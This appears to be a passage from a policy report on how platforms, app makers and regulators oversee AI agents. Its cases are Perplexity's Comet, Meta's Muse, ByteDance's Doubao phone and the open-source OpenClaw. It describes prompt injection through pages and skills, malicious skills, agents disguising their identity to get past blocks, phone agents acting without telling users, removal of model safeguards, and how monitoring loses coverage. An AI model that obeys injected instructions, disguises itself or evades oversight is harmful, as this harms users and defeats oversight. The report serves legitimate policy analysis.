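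Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, but the court left the ruling in place on September 10 (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). On September 21, Amazon filed a new version of its complaint that relies on contract law instead of hacking law (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). Amazon also accused Perplexity of making a claim to the appeals court that its own servers contradicted. This could matter a great deal because the decision depended on how Perplexity's servers and the customer's computer divide the work.

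A contract claim may succeed where the hacking claim failed. The law firm Ropes & Gray points to hiQ, a company that collected public profiles from LinkedIn. The Ninth Circuit ruled in hiQ's favour on the CFAA, but a lower court later found that it had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. The case ended with a permanent injunction against hiQ and $500,000 in damages.

Perplexity's customers may be in a worse position than the company, because they are the ones who accessed Amazon and they agreed to its terms. In a comment published with McCarthy (2026), *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now sue these users. Suing its own customers would be bad publicity, so closing their accounts seems a more realistic threat. Goldman also recalls a 2007 case in which Ticketmaster won against a company whose software helped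 ticket brokers buy up seats, even though the brokers had apparently operated the software.

### Amazon blocks Meta's agent

Amazon asked Meta to remove Amazon's store from Muse, Meta's AI agent, and Meta refused. On September 20, people who had sent Muse to shop on Amazon began to see a message that an unauthorised AI agent was violating the store's conditions of use. Meta had been on the other side of a similar dispute a few months earlier, when the European Commission ordered it to let competitors' assistants back onto WhatsApp.

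Amazon told reporters that Muse doesn't identify itself, appears to capture and store customers' login details, and collects data from their accounts. Meta says that Muse can use passwords and payment details from secure storage without seeing them. Both could be right, since a company can store a password without giving the model access to it.

An Amazon spokesperson compared agents to food delivery apps, saying those apps should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison partly holds, because Amazon may have to deal with the returns when an agent orders the wrong shoes, just as a restaurant gets the complaints when a courier delivers cold food. But Muse's users are already Amazon customers, and Amazon would be selling to them from its own site at its own prices.

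Amazon also makes competing products. Its assistant Rufus recommends items and manages shopping carts, and its "Buy For Me" feature lets people buy from other brands without leaving Amazon's app, according to Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025). According to a headline in TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026), Amazon planned to block Google's and OpenAI's agents too.

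### What an honest label would reveal

A browser sends a short description of itself, called a user-agent string, with every request for a page. Since May 2025, Amazon's conditions of use have required AI agents to identify themselves in this string, according to the consultancy Canopy Management. Comet sent the same string as Google Chrome, so Amazon could not easily tell the Assistant from a person using Chrome.

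Browsers have long imitated more popular ones, as Perplexity did, because websites often give an unfamiliar browser a worse version of a page. Educated Guesswork shows that even Chrome's user-agent string, which identifies the browser to websites, contains the words Mozilla and Safari, and that a smaller browser, Vivaldi, mostly sends Chrome's string. But none of these browsers was hiding that the shopper was software rather than a person.

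A shop that knows which agent is visiting can protect its customers, and it can use the same information against a competitor.

| What the shop does | To protect customers | To weaken a competitor |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks the agent | Stops a version with a known security flaw | Keeps out any agent that competes with its own |
| Asks for another confirmation | Checks that the customer really wants a costly item | Makes the agent so slow that people give up on it |
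| Shows it a different page | Removes reviews that may hide instructions | Fills the page with sponsored products |
| Keeps separate records | Traces a series of mistaken orders to one product | Learns what people ask the competitor to do |

Amazon had told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's agents were not welcome, so Perplexity had good reason to expect Amazon to block Comet if it was honestly labelled as an agent. This weakens Amazon's claim that it mainly wanted openness. But it doesn't fully excuse Perplexity, since customers' banks and the sellers on Amazon also have an interest in knowing when software places an order.

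### Proposals for identifying agents

A user-agent string is only text, and anyone can copy it. A criminal could label a malicious agent "Comet" as easily as Perplexity labelled Comet "Chrome". Engineers at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many of the internet's technical standards, are working on a more reliable way to identify agents, called Web Bot Auth. A developer publishes a cryptographic key, and its agent signs each request with a matching secret key. The website checks the signature against the published key. Another company can't forge the signature without the secret key, although it can still leave its own agent unsigned. OpenAI began signing its ChatGPT agent's requests in 2025.

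Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced in October 2025, uses similar signatures to show a shop that an agent belongs to an approved programme and intends to buy something. The protocol suits payments well because Visa already handles disputes between shops and cardholders, but it also gives another large company a say in which agents can shop.

A signature proves which company's agent sent a request, but not that the customer wanted the purchase or that nobody has hijacked the agent. It also lets a shop block competitors' agents more accurately. One answer might be a certificate showing that an agent has passed a security test without naming its maker. The shop would then find it hard to single out a competitor's agent, or to block a specific product after researchers discover a flaw in it.

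Agent identification will probably work only if developers get something in return. If platforms block agents that identify themselves while disguised ones get through, companies will disguise their agents.

### The platforms' reasons for refusing

Security is Amazon's best argument. Kaba's letter cites published research in which attackers used prompt injection to steal data through Comet. It also cites a test in which the browser visited an obvious phishing site and asked its user for bank details. Someone who controlled an agent in an Amazon account could have goods sent to another address or post false reviews. Amazon would have to deal with the customers even if Perplexity was at fault.

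Educated Guesswork accepts that such attacks are possible but doubts that they alone explain the lawsuit. Ordinary browsers also have serious flaws, and Amazon doesn't sue their makers. Some malicious instructions could be in product pictures on Amazon's own site, where Amazon is well placed to look for them. The Ninth Circuit described Amazon's evidence of cyber risk as limited, but Amazon asked for the order at the start of the case and may produce more evidence.

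Amazon also says it spent money tracing Comet's activity, building a block, and starting again when Perplexity got around it. Much of this expense came from trying to keep the agent out, so it is weak evidence that agents cost a shop more than human customers do. Kaba also complains that Comet may not choose the best price and doesn't offer to add an item to a delivery that is already on its way.

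The letter doesn't mention advertising. Amazon puts sponsored products at the top of many search results pages, and an agent can ignore them. This might please customers, but it would not please Amazon or the sellers who bought the advertisements.

Smaller businesses may have stronger reasons than Amazon to refuse agents. The taxi firm that receives thousands of false bookings can't afford Amazon's security staff, and might reasonably turn away every agent until it finds out who is responsible. Trade groups for retailers, airlines and news publishers all filed briefs in the Perplexity appeal, so the dispute matters to businesses other than Amazon.

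### A right of access

In *Digital Freedom Depends on Access Rights*, Boulos (2025) argues that platforms should not be able to discriminate against people because of the tools they use. An airline can already use AI to raise a fare to the most that a passenger will pay. An agent acting in the passenger's interest could offset some of that advantage by searching across dates and airlines, but only if the airline gives it access. Boulos mentions that Salesforce changed the terms of its messaging service Slack to stop Glean, an AI search company, from using the data of customers who wanted Glean to have it.

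Boulos doesn't think antitrust law is enough, because it deals with monopolies, while refusing agents is common throughout the industry. The two cases support him. The Commission could act against WhatsApp because WhatsApp appeared to be dominant and had previously been open. A messaging app with a tenth of the market could have banned the same chatbots. American law is even more permissive and generally lets companies choose whom they deal with.

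Boulos is head of policy at Imbue, which makes tools for building agents and would benefit from such a right. His article is more persuasive about the need for access than about how a platform should treat a dangerous agent or who should pay for its mistakes.

Senator Mark Warner released a discussion draft of the AI AGENT Act on June 29, 2026. According to the law professor Goodman's *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* (2026), the draft would require online platforms with at least 50 million American customers or subscribers to maintain an interface for outside agents on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. A user could authorise an agent to shop, choose content or change account settings, and could withdraw that permission at any time.

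In return, the agent's provider would have to register it with the FTC. The agent would have to protect the user's data, record its actions in real time, and avoid benefiting itself or its maker in ways that harm the user. It could not pass its authority to another agent without permission. Independent bodies could certify that an agent meets these duties, and in a lawsuit the court would presume that a certified provider had complied unless the other side proved otherwise.

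The duties would also apply to a platform's own agents. If an Amazon customer chose Alexa, Alexa would have to serve the customer's interests and not Amazon's. This would be a significant improvement on the Android order's certificate requirement, which doesn't apply to Gemini.

Some of the draft's requirements may be beyond current technology. Goodman writes that nobody can yet reliably record why an agent did something, as opposed to what it did. An agent's loyalty to its user is also hard to test. If Alexa recommends Amazon-brand batteries, it may be favouring Amazon, or it may have predicted that the customer cares most about price. Goodman also worries that the FTC has become less independent since the Supreme Court in 2026 upheld the president's power to fire its commissioners. A president could then pressure the FTC, which would decide which agents may register. The draft is only a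 basis for discussion and is several steps from becoming law.

### What happens to oversight

If platforms may refuse any agent they like, each large website becomes a point of oversight. Amazon can see every order in its store and can block an agent there wherever the agent runs, even one like Dots that may bypass the user's phone entirely. But Amazon is accountable to almost nobody for that decision, and blocking encourages developers to disguise their agents. Perplexity got around Amazon's block in a day. The blocking of ByteDance's Doubao phone assistant by Chinese apps raises the same question of who should decide which agents are allowed.

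A ban can also reduce what the platform oversees. Someone who can no longer reach ChatGPT on WhatsApp will probably open OpenAI's own app, where Meta can't suspend a chatbot that sends spam or helps with fraud. The Commission's order brings back the earlier terms, which presumably let Meta act against such abuses. Meta would then be enforcing rules against its competitors, so the Commission would need to check that Meta treats Meta AI's failings as seriously as theirs.

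The Ninth Circuit's ruling also gives developers a legal reason to route an agent's actions through the user's own computer, where the browser and operating system can still observe or stop them. But it weakens one of the developer's reasons to supervise the agent, because the user is now the responsible party under the hacking laws. The user is usually least able to notice a prompt injection. Perplexity is much better placed to prevent the harm because it sees the screenshots and sends the instructions, and the ability to prevent harm is one of Kraakman's conditions for making a gatekeeper responsible.

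An unconditional right of access would be the worst outcome for the taxi firm, which would have to accept bookings from agents it couldn't identify. If agents had to identify themselves to gain access, the firm could limit each one to a few bookings an hour and send its developer a list of false bookings. The developer could then find the account behind them, which the taxi firm can't do alone. Under Warner's draft, though, a local taxi firm would be far too small to have to admit agents, and it would benefit from the scheme only if registered agents identified themselves everywhere.

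## The Doubao phone and the Chinese apps that blocked it

Amazon sued over a shopping agent that had got around its block. In December 2025, Chinese apps stopped the Doubao phone's more powerful agent within days, without going to court.

On December 1, ByteDance and the phone maker ZTE released the Nubia M153, which had an agent called the Doubao Mobile Assistant built into its operating system. The phone was a prototype for developers and industry professionals. It cost 3,499 yuan, about $495, and the first batch of around 30,000 sold out. If someone asked for a milk tea, the assistant would open a delivery app, choose a shop and fill in the order, then leave the user to pay.

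### A permission meant for the phone's maker

Android normally stops one app from pressing buttons in another. ZTE lifted this restriction for Doubao by granting it INJECT_EVENTS, a permission that lets software send taps to other apps. Lv, Li and Zheng report in *WeChat, Some Chinese Banking Apps Block Access to ByteDance's New AI Agent* that phone makers usually reserve this permission for their own system components. The assistant could also read the screen, so it could operate an app without the developer's cooperation, as Google's screen automation can.

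ByteDance had approached bigger phone makers first. Those with their own AI models would accept Doubao only as a component and refused to give it control of the system, according to 虎嗅's *豆包正在制造它的“魂器”，中兴是第一个* (2026). ZTE had more to gain from the partnership because its Nubia brand sold so few phones that market researchers didn't list it separately.

Doubao's team said the assistant needed the user's authorisation, would not handle payments or identity checks, and would not store screen content in the cloud for training. But for complex tasks, the phone sent a picture of the screen to ByteDance's servers at each step. Sacks (2026), in *China's Agentic AI Controversy*, describes a viral video in which a user found their bank balance on other devices signed in to Doubao. Information from a banking app had apparently left the phone, though the video doesn't prove that ByteDance kept screenshots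 or trained on them.

### Four days of blocks

On December 2, WeChat logged out some people who had used the assistant in the app, citing an "abnormality in the login environment". Tencent owns WeChat, which people in China use for messages, payments and bookings. The company said it had taken no specific action and that its existing security checks might have caused the logouts. The next day, ByteDance withdrew the assistant's ability to operate WeChat.

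Alibaba's shopping app Taobao crashed, logged users out or prompted them to prove they were human. Alipay, Alibaba's payment affiliate, also blocked the assistant. Agricultural Bank of China and China Construction Bank told customers in their apps to turn the assistant off before continuing.

On December 5, ByteDance restricted three more uses: financial apps, games, and collecting the small rewards that some apps give for things like watching advertisements (符, 2026, *突发！豆包想操纵手机，被腾讯和阿里们集体“封杀*).

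### Why the apps could stop an agent inside the phone

Although the assistant controlled the phone's screen, Tencent could log users out of WeChat from its servers, and ByteDance could do nothing about this from the phone. ByteDance also had little bargaining power, because few people in China would buy a phone that might lock them out of WeChat.

It is less obvious how the apps recognised the agent. Sacks reports that banks could not tell its taps from a person's, but the banks' warnings show that their apps had detected the assistant on the phone. An app can check for particular software or a particular phone model without identifying who or what made each tap.

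In September 2026, Tencent's game Honor of Kings similarly logged out some owners of the second Doubao phone. At the time, ByteDance let the assistant operate outside apps only with the developer's consent, so the phone or its software probably triggered the logouts, rather than anything the agent did.

There is good reason for a security system to treat such an agent as an intruder. Malicious software that steals from bank accounts also reads the screen and presses buttons, and the bank can't tell whether the customer authorized those actions. Mistakenly blocking a customer, who then has to log in again, does less harm than letting in a thief who may take the customer's savings.

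### Security arguments and commercial ones

Tencent's chief executive, Pony Ma, publicly questioned whether it was safe to send people's screens to the cloud. Chen Tianhao, a professor at Tsinghua University, worries that people who want convenience will give a single agent the information that used to be scattered across many apps. Chen recommends a standard that would have the agent stop before a risky action and return control to the user.

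Other phones had similar problems. The Nanfang Compliance Technology Research Institute tested six phones with AI agents and found that the agents used accessibility features, which Android provides for people with disabilities, to read private screens and press buttons without telling the user. Some phones left these features on after the agent hailed a ride.

Sang Jitao, a professor at Beijing Jiaotong University, gave a blunt commercial explanation, saying the phone had "taken a bite out of someone else's cake". Zhou Jingping, chief security officer of the security company Knownsec, said internet companies regard data as their lifeline. Pradeep Varakantham, a computer scientist at Singapore Management University, pointed out that apps lose advertising income when people spend less time in them. He also worried about who would be responsible for an agent's mistakes, according to the university.

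Two lawyers, Jiang Guoqiang and Mei Zhen, argued at a 2026 seminar at Fudan University that platforms block agents mainly out of commercial interest, and that security is often only the public explanation (reported in 宁 (2026), *你的AI助手要被App挡在门外？*).

Tencent's history gives some support to this view. It reported Huawei to regulators in 2017 over a phone feature that suggested restaurants based on WeChat conversations, and in 2020 it blocked links from two rival office apps, according to Caixin's *In Depth* (2025). Tencent gave privacy as its reason both times.

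The banks' stated concerns are easier to believe, since ByteDance later barred the agent from all financial apps. Commercial motives seem stronger for DeepSeek and Kimi, two chatbots that also blocked Doubao. They store private conversations, which is a reason for caution, but they also compete directly with Doubao.

Alipay and the delivery company Meituan refused Doubao but are among the first partners of a planned agent phone from the AI company StepFun, according to DoNews' *第二代豆包手机开售，智能体手机到了交卷时间* (2026). They evidently don't object to every phone agent. They may prefer StepFun because it is a weaker competitor than ByteDance. But if StepFun's agent uses functions that the apps provide, it would also be safer than one that reads their screens.

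### A protocol for saying no

ByteDance tried to settle the dispute by publishing the Screen Automation Execution Protocol (SAEP), which lets an app's developer specify what the agent may do. It also released a consumer version of the assistant on September 14, 2026, and the Nubia NaviX Ultra went on sale with it two days later for 5,999 yuan.

A taxi company could let the agent search for a car but not cancel a trip by forbidding actions on particular pages. It could also block only screenshots or simulated typing. Before each action, the phone checks the agent's identity, the system's security rules, the developer's policy and the user's permission. 闫 (2026) adds in *豆包手机，先踩了一脚刹车* that the operating system enforces the result, so the restriction doesn't depend only on the agent obeying it. The protocol also provides for recording each requested action and its outcome.

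For the first 30 days, the assistant could operate only system apps, ByteDance's own apps and apps whose developers had agreed. Owners of the first phone lost functions they had been using for months, such as ordering taxis and food. On October 14, ByteDance began letting the assistant operate every app whose developer had not refused, starting with those it considered lower risk.

A company that doesn't object is therefore treated as having consented. A large company has lawyers to notice such an announcement, but a small taxi firm may not discover the protocol until an agent starts booking its cars. The firm can still refuse at any time.

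Many developers refused to let the phone's agent operate their apps. ByteDance listed 151 such apps on October 14 and 155 by that evening, including 66 from Tencent and its affiliates and 23 from Alibaba and its affiliates (中国宁波网, *腾讯、阿里、美团……155款应用拒绝了豆包手机*, 2026). People could still install and use these apps by hand, but the agent could no longer operate WeChat, Taobao, Alipay or Meituan for them.

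A week later the list reached 166, according to 凤凰网's *豆包手机“拒绝清单”增至166款* (2026). ByteDance added 22 apps but also replaced the separate entries for financial apps with a single category. It now blocks the agent from financial apps itself, whether or not the bank has objected. The new refusals included Didi, China's largest ride-hailing company. Its smaller competitor Caocao had agreed to let the agent in, so users can still order a taxi through it, but only from a company that accepts it.

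Tencent has meanwhile built its own way for agents to reach WeChat. In June 2026 it began letting developers open their mini-programs, small apps that run inside WeChat, to AI. The first testers included Didi, Meituan and the online retailer JD.com. Tencent is also working with Honor and other phone makers on a system in which the phone's agent passes tasks to WeChat's agent. Under these arrangements Tencent decides what an outside agent can do, whereas ByteDance and the user decided that on the first Doubao phone.

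### Whether the app has to consent

Chinese lawyers use the term "dual authorisation" for the requirement that an agent have permission from both the user and the app. On the day the first phone came out, a Chinese standards body, the Cloud Computing Standards and Open Source Promotion Committee, published guidelines saying that agents must not imitate users to get past an app's verification. Lv and colleagues noted that a working dual-authorisation system would take longer.

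The rule comes from court decisions about unfair competition, and no statute imposes it generally. *AI智能体的数据授权谁说了算* (冀, 2026), a commentary on the dispute, objects mainly that the rule would give thousands of apps a veto over what people do with their own accounts. Booking a flight would be lawful if the passenger pressed the button but unlawful if the passenger's agent did. The commentary accepts that platforms have legitimate concerns about mass automation and agents that collect too much data.

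However, a 2025 revision of China's unfair competition law forbids companies to obtain another company's data by circumventing its technical protections. An agent that gets past a login check might break that rule even with the user's permission. ByteDance avoided the question by withdrawing functions instead of working around the blocks.

At the Fudan seminar, most speakers thought the user's permission should be enough for everyday tasks, but that payments and other sensitive actions should require stricter checks. Speakers also wanted agent makers to keep complete records. But the seminar was about the legal status of agents, and the published account gives much less space to the companies that had blocked them.

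Regulators have mostly used the phone as their point of oversight. On July 15, 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China published its first list of registered AI services that run on phones, covering seven companies including Apple, Huawei and Nubia. Beijing's internet regulator registered the Doubao assistant the same day. Registration gives a company a legal basis for offering the service, but 虎嗅's *5999元买AI智能体，二代豆包手机值不值？* (2026) cautions that it doesn't amount to approval of every function. The NaviX Ultra also needed a network licence from the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which it received on September 1.

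The ministry extended these checks on November 6 with a notice on phones, tablets and wearable devices with preinstalled agents. *工业和信息化部：加强智能体终端设备进网管理* (周, 2026) reports that the notice calls for risk assessments and for controls on agents' permissions, data security and task execution. Before a company upgrades an agent on phones already in use, experts must assess its plan. These experts may still miss important changes, because ByteDance, like xAI with Grok, can change the model on its servers without updating the phone.

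The notice also encourages app developers to declare whether agents may use their apps. This officially supports the idea behind SAEP, but it is weaker than requiring developers' consent before every use. Its effect will depend largely on whether regulators accept ByteDance treating silence as consent.

### The features that went offline in July

In July 2026, Alibaba and then ByteDance announced that they were taking "AI agent features" in their Qwen and Doubao products offline to comply with new rules on human-like AI services (Trivium China, *ByteDance joins Ali in pulling AI agents offline*, 2026). The withdrawals could easily look like a ban on agents that carry out tasks.

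The features were more likely chat personas. Chinese companies use the same word, *zhinengti*, for an agent that orders food and for a chatbot with a name and personality chosen by its user. The rules concern AI that imitates a person, a description that fits such chatbots much better than it fits agents that order food.

The Doubao phone also kept working. Beijing's regulator registered its assistant about a week after the announcement, and owners of the first phone could use it to order taxis until September, when ByteDance itself imposed a pause. It is unclear exactly which features the two companies withdrew, but they did not withdraw the phone's ability to operate apps. The episode is therefore poor evidence of how China regulates agents that perform tasks.

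### When several companies can say no

Google's services are largely unavailable in China, so each Android manufacturer runs its own app store and assistant. Tencent and Alibaba control many of the accounts an agent needs. No single company could approve every step the Doubao agent took between a user's request and a purchase, but several could block some of those steps.

| Who | What they controlled | What they did |
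|---|---|---|
| ZTE | Permissions in the phone's system | Let the agent operate other apps |
| ByteDance | The model and the agent | Withdrew functions, then let developers refuse |
| Tencent, Alibaba and the banks | Users' accounts | Logged people out, showed warnings, later refused access |
| Government regulators | Registration and network licences | Approved the second phone, then tightened the rules |

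This arrangement has an advantage over relying on one platform. ZTE had a commercial reason to give the agent as much access as possible, but the banks could protect their customers without first persuading ZTE to change its mind. The apps also acted while the agent was on only about 30,000 phones.

But each company protected its own accounts, and none had to judge whether the agent was safe overall. Tencent and Alibaba did not explain their refusals in October, even though both are building competing agents and their apps made up more than half of the list. A user who thinks WeChat's refusal is unfair has no obvious place to appeal. If an app's developer never responds to ByteDance, the app's customers depend mainly on ByteDance's judgement of the risk.

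The phones also account for a tiny part of Doubao's use. The NaviX Ultra had about 370,000 reservations before it went on sale, while the ordinary Doubao app had 382 million monthly users. Even if every reservation became a sale, checks on the phone would cover about one Doubao user in a thousand.

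## Agents that bypass the platforms

The Doubao phone needed a manufacturer's permission to operate apps, and it was of little use once those apps blocked it. OpenClaw, a free AI agent that people install on their own computers, doesn't depend on a phone maker, and no app store can stop people from downloading it. Its code is open source, so anyone can copy and change it.

### The parts of OpenClaw

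To book a taxi to the airport with OpenClaw, a user writes the request in an ordinary chat app. *Agents Unleashed*, an introduction from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists Telegram, WhatsApp, Slack and iMessage among the choices. The message goes to the Gateway, a program on the user's machine that manages the agent's connections to services such as email and calendars. The Gateway adds any information the task needs, such as the time of a flight, and sends the request to a model. It then carries out the model's instructions until the taxi is on its way.

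The user's preferences and the record of the agent's actions stay on the machine. *OpenClaw Shows AI Agents Don't Need to Be Vertically Integrated* (FitzGerald, 2026) explains that the user can therefore replace Claude with ChatGPT or DeepSeek through a one-line command, without starting over. Users can also add skills, which are written instructions for particular tasks, from a public directory called ClawHub.

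The agent can run any command on the computer, read and change files, and send messages. According to OpenClaw's *Security trust model*, an agent with a single owner runs commands without asking for approval unless the owner changes the setting. The project advises owners to restrict who can message the agent and what it can reach, and to assume that someone will manipulate the model.

### How far it has spread

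Peter Steinberger, an Austrian developer, published the first version in November 2025. Willison (2026) noted that 600 people had contributed to the code by February 15, when it had 196,000 stars, which work like bookmarks, on the code-sharing site GitHub. Monthly changes to the code peaked at 16,832 in May and fell to 7,124 in June, according to *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026).

Nobody knows how many people use OpenClaw. The best current figure on its use comes from OpenRouter, a service that sells access to hundreds of models through one account. OpenRouter's *OpenClaw* page listed 10.5 trillion tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) in early December 2026, apparently for a single month. Chinese developers made eight of the ten models that OpenClaw users chose most, and the only OpenAI model among them accounted for about 1% of the tokens. These figures leave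 out people who pay a model developer directly or run a model at home. Token counts are also a poor guide to the number of users, because an agent that runs all night can use more tokens than hundreds of people asking questions.

*ASTELD* (2026), a proposal for classifying agents, cites reports that about 500,000 installations were reachable from the internet in late March. The number of users could be lower, because one person may run several installations, or higher, because the count omits those that careful owners keep off the public internet. Even five million people would be less than half a percent of OpenAI's weekly users.

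### The security record

According to *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026), OpenClaw's maintainers published 602 security advisories between January 31 and May 15, 2026, or nearly six a day. The total is high partly because many researchers were examining a popular project that disclosed its flaws openly, so it doesn't prove that OpenClaw is worse than a closed product. It also leaves out much of the danger, because OpenClaw doesn't count prompt injection as a vulnerability unless the attack also bypasses a security control.

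Malicious skills appeared almost immediately. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reports that by February 5, investigators had traced at least 1,184 of them to twelve ClawHub accounts. Many stole passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. Publishing a skill required only a text file and an account more than a week old.

ClawHub kept growing, from 33,399 skills in March to 65,175 in June. Xiong and Zhang found that 78% of them had neither a star nor a comment, so there was little sign that other users had checked them. ClawHub also displays results from three automated scanners, but they disagreed about more than a third of the skills all three had examined. Two human reviewers judged a sample of 180 skills, and the scanners had flagged between 22% and 61% of those the reviewers considered worrying. The sample came from a set of 276 skills with complete records, so the rates may differ across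 the whole directory.

ClawHub could still serve as a point of oversight. Its operators can remove a skill so that no one else can download it there, much as Apple can remove an app. They have less power than Apple because OpenClaw also accepts skills from elsewhere.

### How companies and governments responded

In March 2026 the Chinese government restricted the use of OpenClaw at state agencies, state-owned companies and banks, citing risks such as leaked or deleted data. Meanwhile, several local governments were offering support to businesses that built on OpenClaw. An employer can enforce a ban on its own computers, but that doesn't stop people from using the agent at home.

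Companies also had to worry about employees who installed OpenClaw themselves. Krebs on Security (2026) reported in March that such agents were changing organisations' security priorities and making it harder to tell a trusted colleague from an insider threat. Microsoft's Satya Nadella compared OpenClaw to a virus in February, but by May his company was testing a desktop product based on it.

Other companies were quicker to adopt the idea. Xiaomi, Moonshot and Zhipu released similar agents, and Nvidia released NemoClaw, a version of OpenClaw with added security and privacy tools. OpenAI hired Steinberger, who handed the project to a non-profit foundation. If most people end up using these companies' versions, regulators will again have a company to deal with, although anyone will still be able to use the original code instead.

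### Direct access and open-weight models

Someone who runs OpenClaw with Claude still sends every request to Anthropic through its paid developer API. Anthropic can refuse a request or close the account. This makes the model developer a much better point of oversight than the phone or the app store, since the agent might not use either.

But a person who loses access to one model can switch to another within minutes, and people can lie about who they are. In a joint report with the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) describes federal findings that Chinese AI companies used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models and copy their abilities.

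Users can run an open-weight model without going through its developer. The joint report, published on November 20, found that American businesses already use Chinese open-weight models widely, and that much of this use is hard to track. A company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and put it into another product without disclosing where it came from. Someone with a few thousand dollars of computing power can also remove the model's safeguards.

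The committees examined Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding tool. Airbnb runs adapted versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on American servers, and one assistant handles about 80,000 customer interactions a day, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Airbnb had no commercial agreement with a Chinese developer, so Alibaba could not have cut it off by closing an account. But Airbnb can see and stop what the assistant does, and American regulators can easily reach Airbnb. Open-weight models are therefore much easier to oversee when a large business runs them than when an anonymous individual does.

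*US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists some of the committees' recommendations, including barring Chinese models from federal contract work and creating an AI bill of materials, a record of the models inside a product. Such a record would help companies that don't know which models their suppliers use, but it would do little to stop someone from concealing a model on purpose.

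| How someone books the taxi | Who can read the request to the model | Who can stop the booking |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini on an Android phone | Google | Google or the taxi company |
| OpenClaw with a commercial model | The model's developer, and any broker in between | The developer, until the user switches, or the taxi company |
| OpenClaw with an open-weight model on a rented server | Normally only the user | The hosting company or the taxi company |
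| OpenClaw with an open-weight model at home | Only the user | The taxi company |

In the last three cases, the chat service can also close the account the user sends messages from. OpenAI's Dots bypass the phone too, but they still depend on OpenAI.

### A hypothetical calculation

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose people have 1,000 harmful sessions with AI agents in a month, and 700 of them pass through large platforms. The platforms log 90% of those sessions, or 630, and flag 80% of the logged ones, or 504. They catch about half of all the harmful sessions:

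0.7 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.504

The platforms then introduce stricter checks, and half of the harmful sessions on them move to places where nobody is looking. Only 350 remain. At the same rates, the platforms log 315 and flag 252, about a quarter of the original 1,000:

0.35 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.252

This would look like a success in the platforms' own reports, because they would still flag 72% of the harmful sessions on their services, and the number of those sessions would have halved. Better detection could not make up for the loss, since even a perfect system would miss the 650 harmful sessions that happen elsewhere.

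The result improves if the checks make some people give up. If 100 of the 350 departing sessions never took place, there would be 100 fewer harmful sessions, and the platforms would catch 28% of the remaining 900. Whether people give up or move elsewhere depends on why they were using the platform.

### Who stays and who leaves

Most ordinary users will stay on the platforms. Someone whose agent buys the wrong flight, or obeys an instruction hidden in a restaurant review, meant no harm and has no reason to avoid a safety check. The person who hid the instruction may never have used Chrome, but still has to get past its defences to reach someone who uses it. Platforms are therefore well placed to prevent accidents and protect users from attack.

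Controls can also reduce casual abuse. Grok produced far more sexualised images than the leading specialised websites, which suggests that many people made them because the tool was already in front of them, and that some would not have searched for another.

Professional criminals have much more reason to move off the platforms. An early example may be the break-ins at several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October 2026. According to public reports cited by the House Homeland Security Committee, the attacker used an open-source hacking tool with a DeepSeek model. Closing an account at OpenAI or Google would not have stopped that attack. Open-weight models are also becoming more useful to criminals. The committee describes an American developer's finding that a new Zhipu model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Claude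 Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from general release five months earlier.

Losing an account might stop a lazy person from sending thousands of false taxi bookings, but a determined competitor could install OpenClaw and continue.

OpenClaw also attracts people who leave the platforms for good reasons, such as privacy, price or a dislike of large companies. They can still make mistakes or become victims, and they no longer have a platform's protection. One of the project's maintainers warned that it was too dangerous for people who can't use a command line. Version 2.0, released in August, made installation easier but left the sandbox, which isolates untrusted code, off by default. More people may therefore take on risks they don't understand.

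### The case for agents controlled by users

Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025), in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, argue that society should want more people to leave the established platforms. They expect the companies that dominate search, shopping and communication to control most agents by default, because these companies already have the users, data and money. Such an agent would know its user intimately while serving a company with something to sell. It could steer the user's purchases and decide what news they see, and its years of knowledge about them would make it hard to replace.

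Kapoor and colleagues also object to platforms' power to make rules. If a platform's agent is involved in everything a person does online, the platform could use it to block whatever it disallows, whether or not the rule is legitimate. They point out that a determined attacker can get around a model's guardrails, while most ordinary users can't. This is a serious problem for oversight through platforms, because it may work best on the people who pose the least danger.

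Their alternative is the "agent advocate", which represents only its user and runs on the user's hardware or in an encrypted private cloud. They assume few people will build their own, so small companies would have to supply them. To make this possible, they want governments to fund open models and computing power, support common standards, and stop platforms from shutting the agents out.

OpenClaw shows that part of this is practical. It keeps the user's data locally, works with competing models and needs no platform's approval. But it may not be loyal to the user, because the model inside it could favour its developer's interests or follow an attacker's instructions. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has solved this problem.

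Kapoor and colleagues also admit that decentralised agents are "riskier" and may embolden malicious users. They argue that agents would need credentials and that independent clearinghouses would check transactions between agents for fraud. But someone planning a fraud will use an agent with a credential only if websites refuse agents without one, and whoever issues the credentials then has much of the power that Google has over Android certificates. Kapoor and colleagues think clearinghouses would not become new platforms because each would perform only one function, but a clearinghouse that handled most transactions could still shut an agent out of much of the economy.

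### Losing central updates and monitoring

Google can fix a flaw in Chrome's agent for most users within days, but people who run open-weight models on their own computers have to update the software themselves. *Ollama in the Wild* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how often they do. Daily internet scans over a year found 152,137 addresses where anyone could connect to Ollama, a popular program for running these models. For each of five known flaws, owners upgraded the software in place at between 0.43% and 2.90% of the addresses with a vulnerable version. Security improved mainly because old addresses disappeared and new ones appeared with newer software.

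These rates probably overstate how many owners neglect updates. An owner whose address changed before an update would not count as having upgraded, and people who leave a server open to the internet are unlikely to be the most careful owners. OpenClaw may also be updated more often than Ollama, since OpenClaw's *v2026.10.1* (2026) documentation includes automatic updates. But the owner decides whether to use them, and the half a million installations left exposed in March suggest that many owners lacked security expertise.

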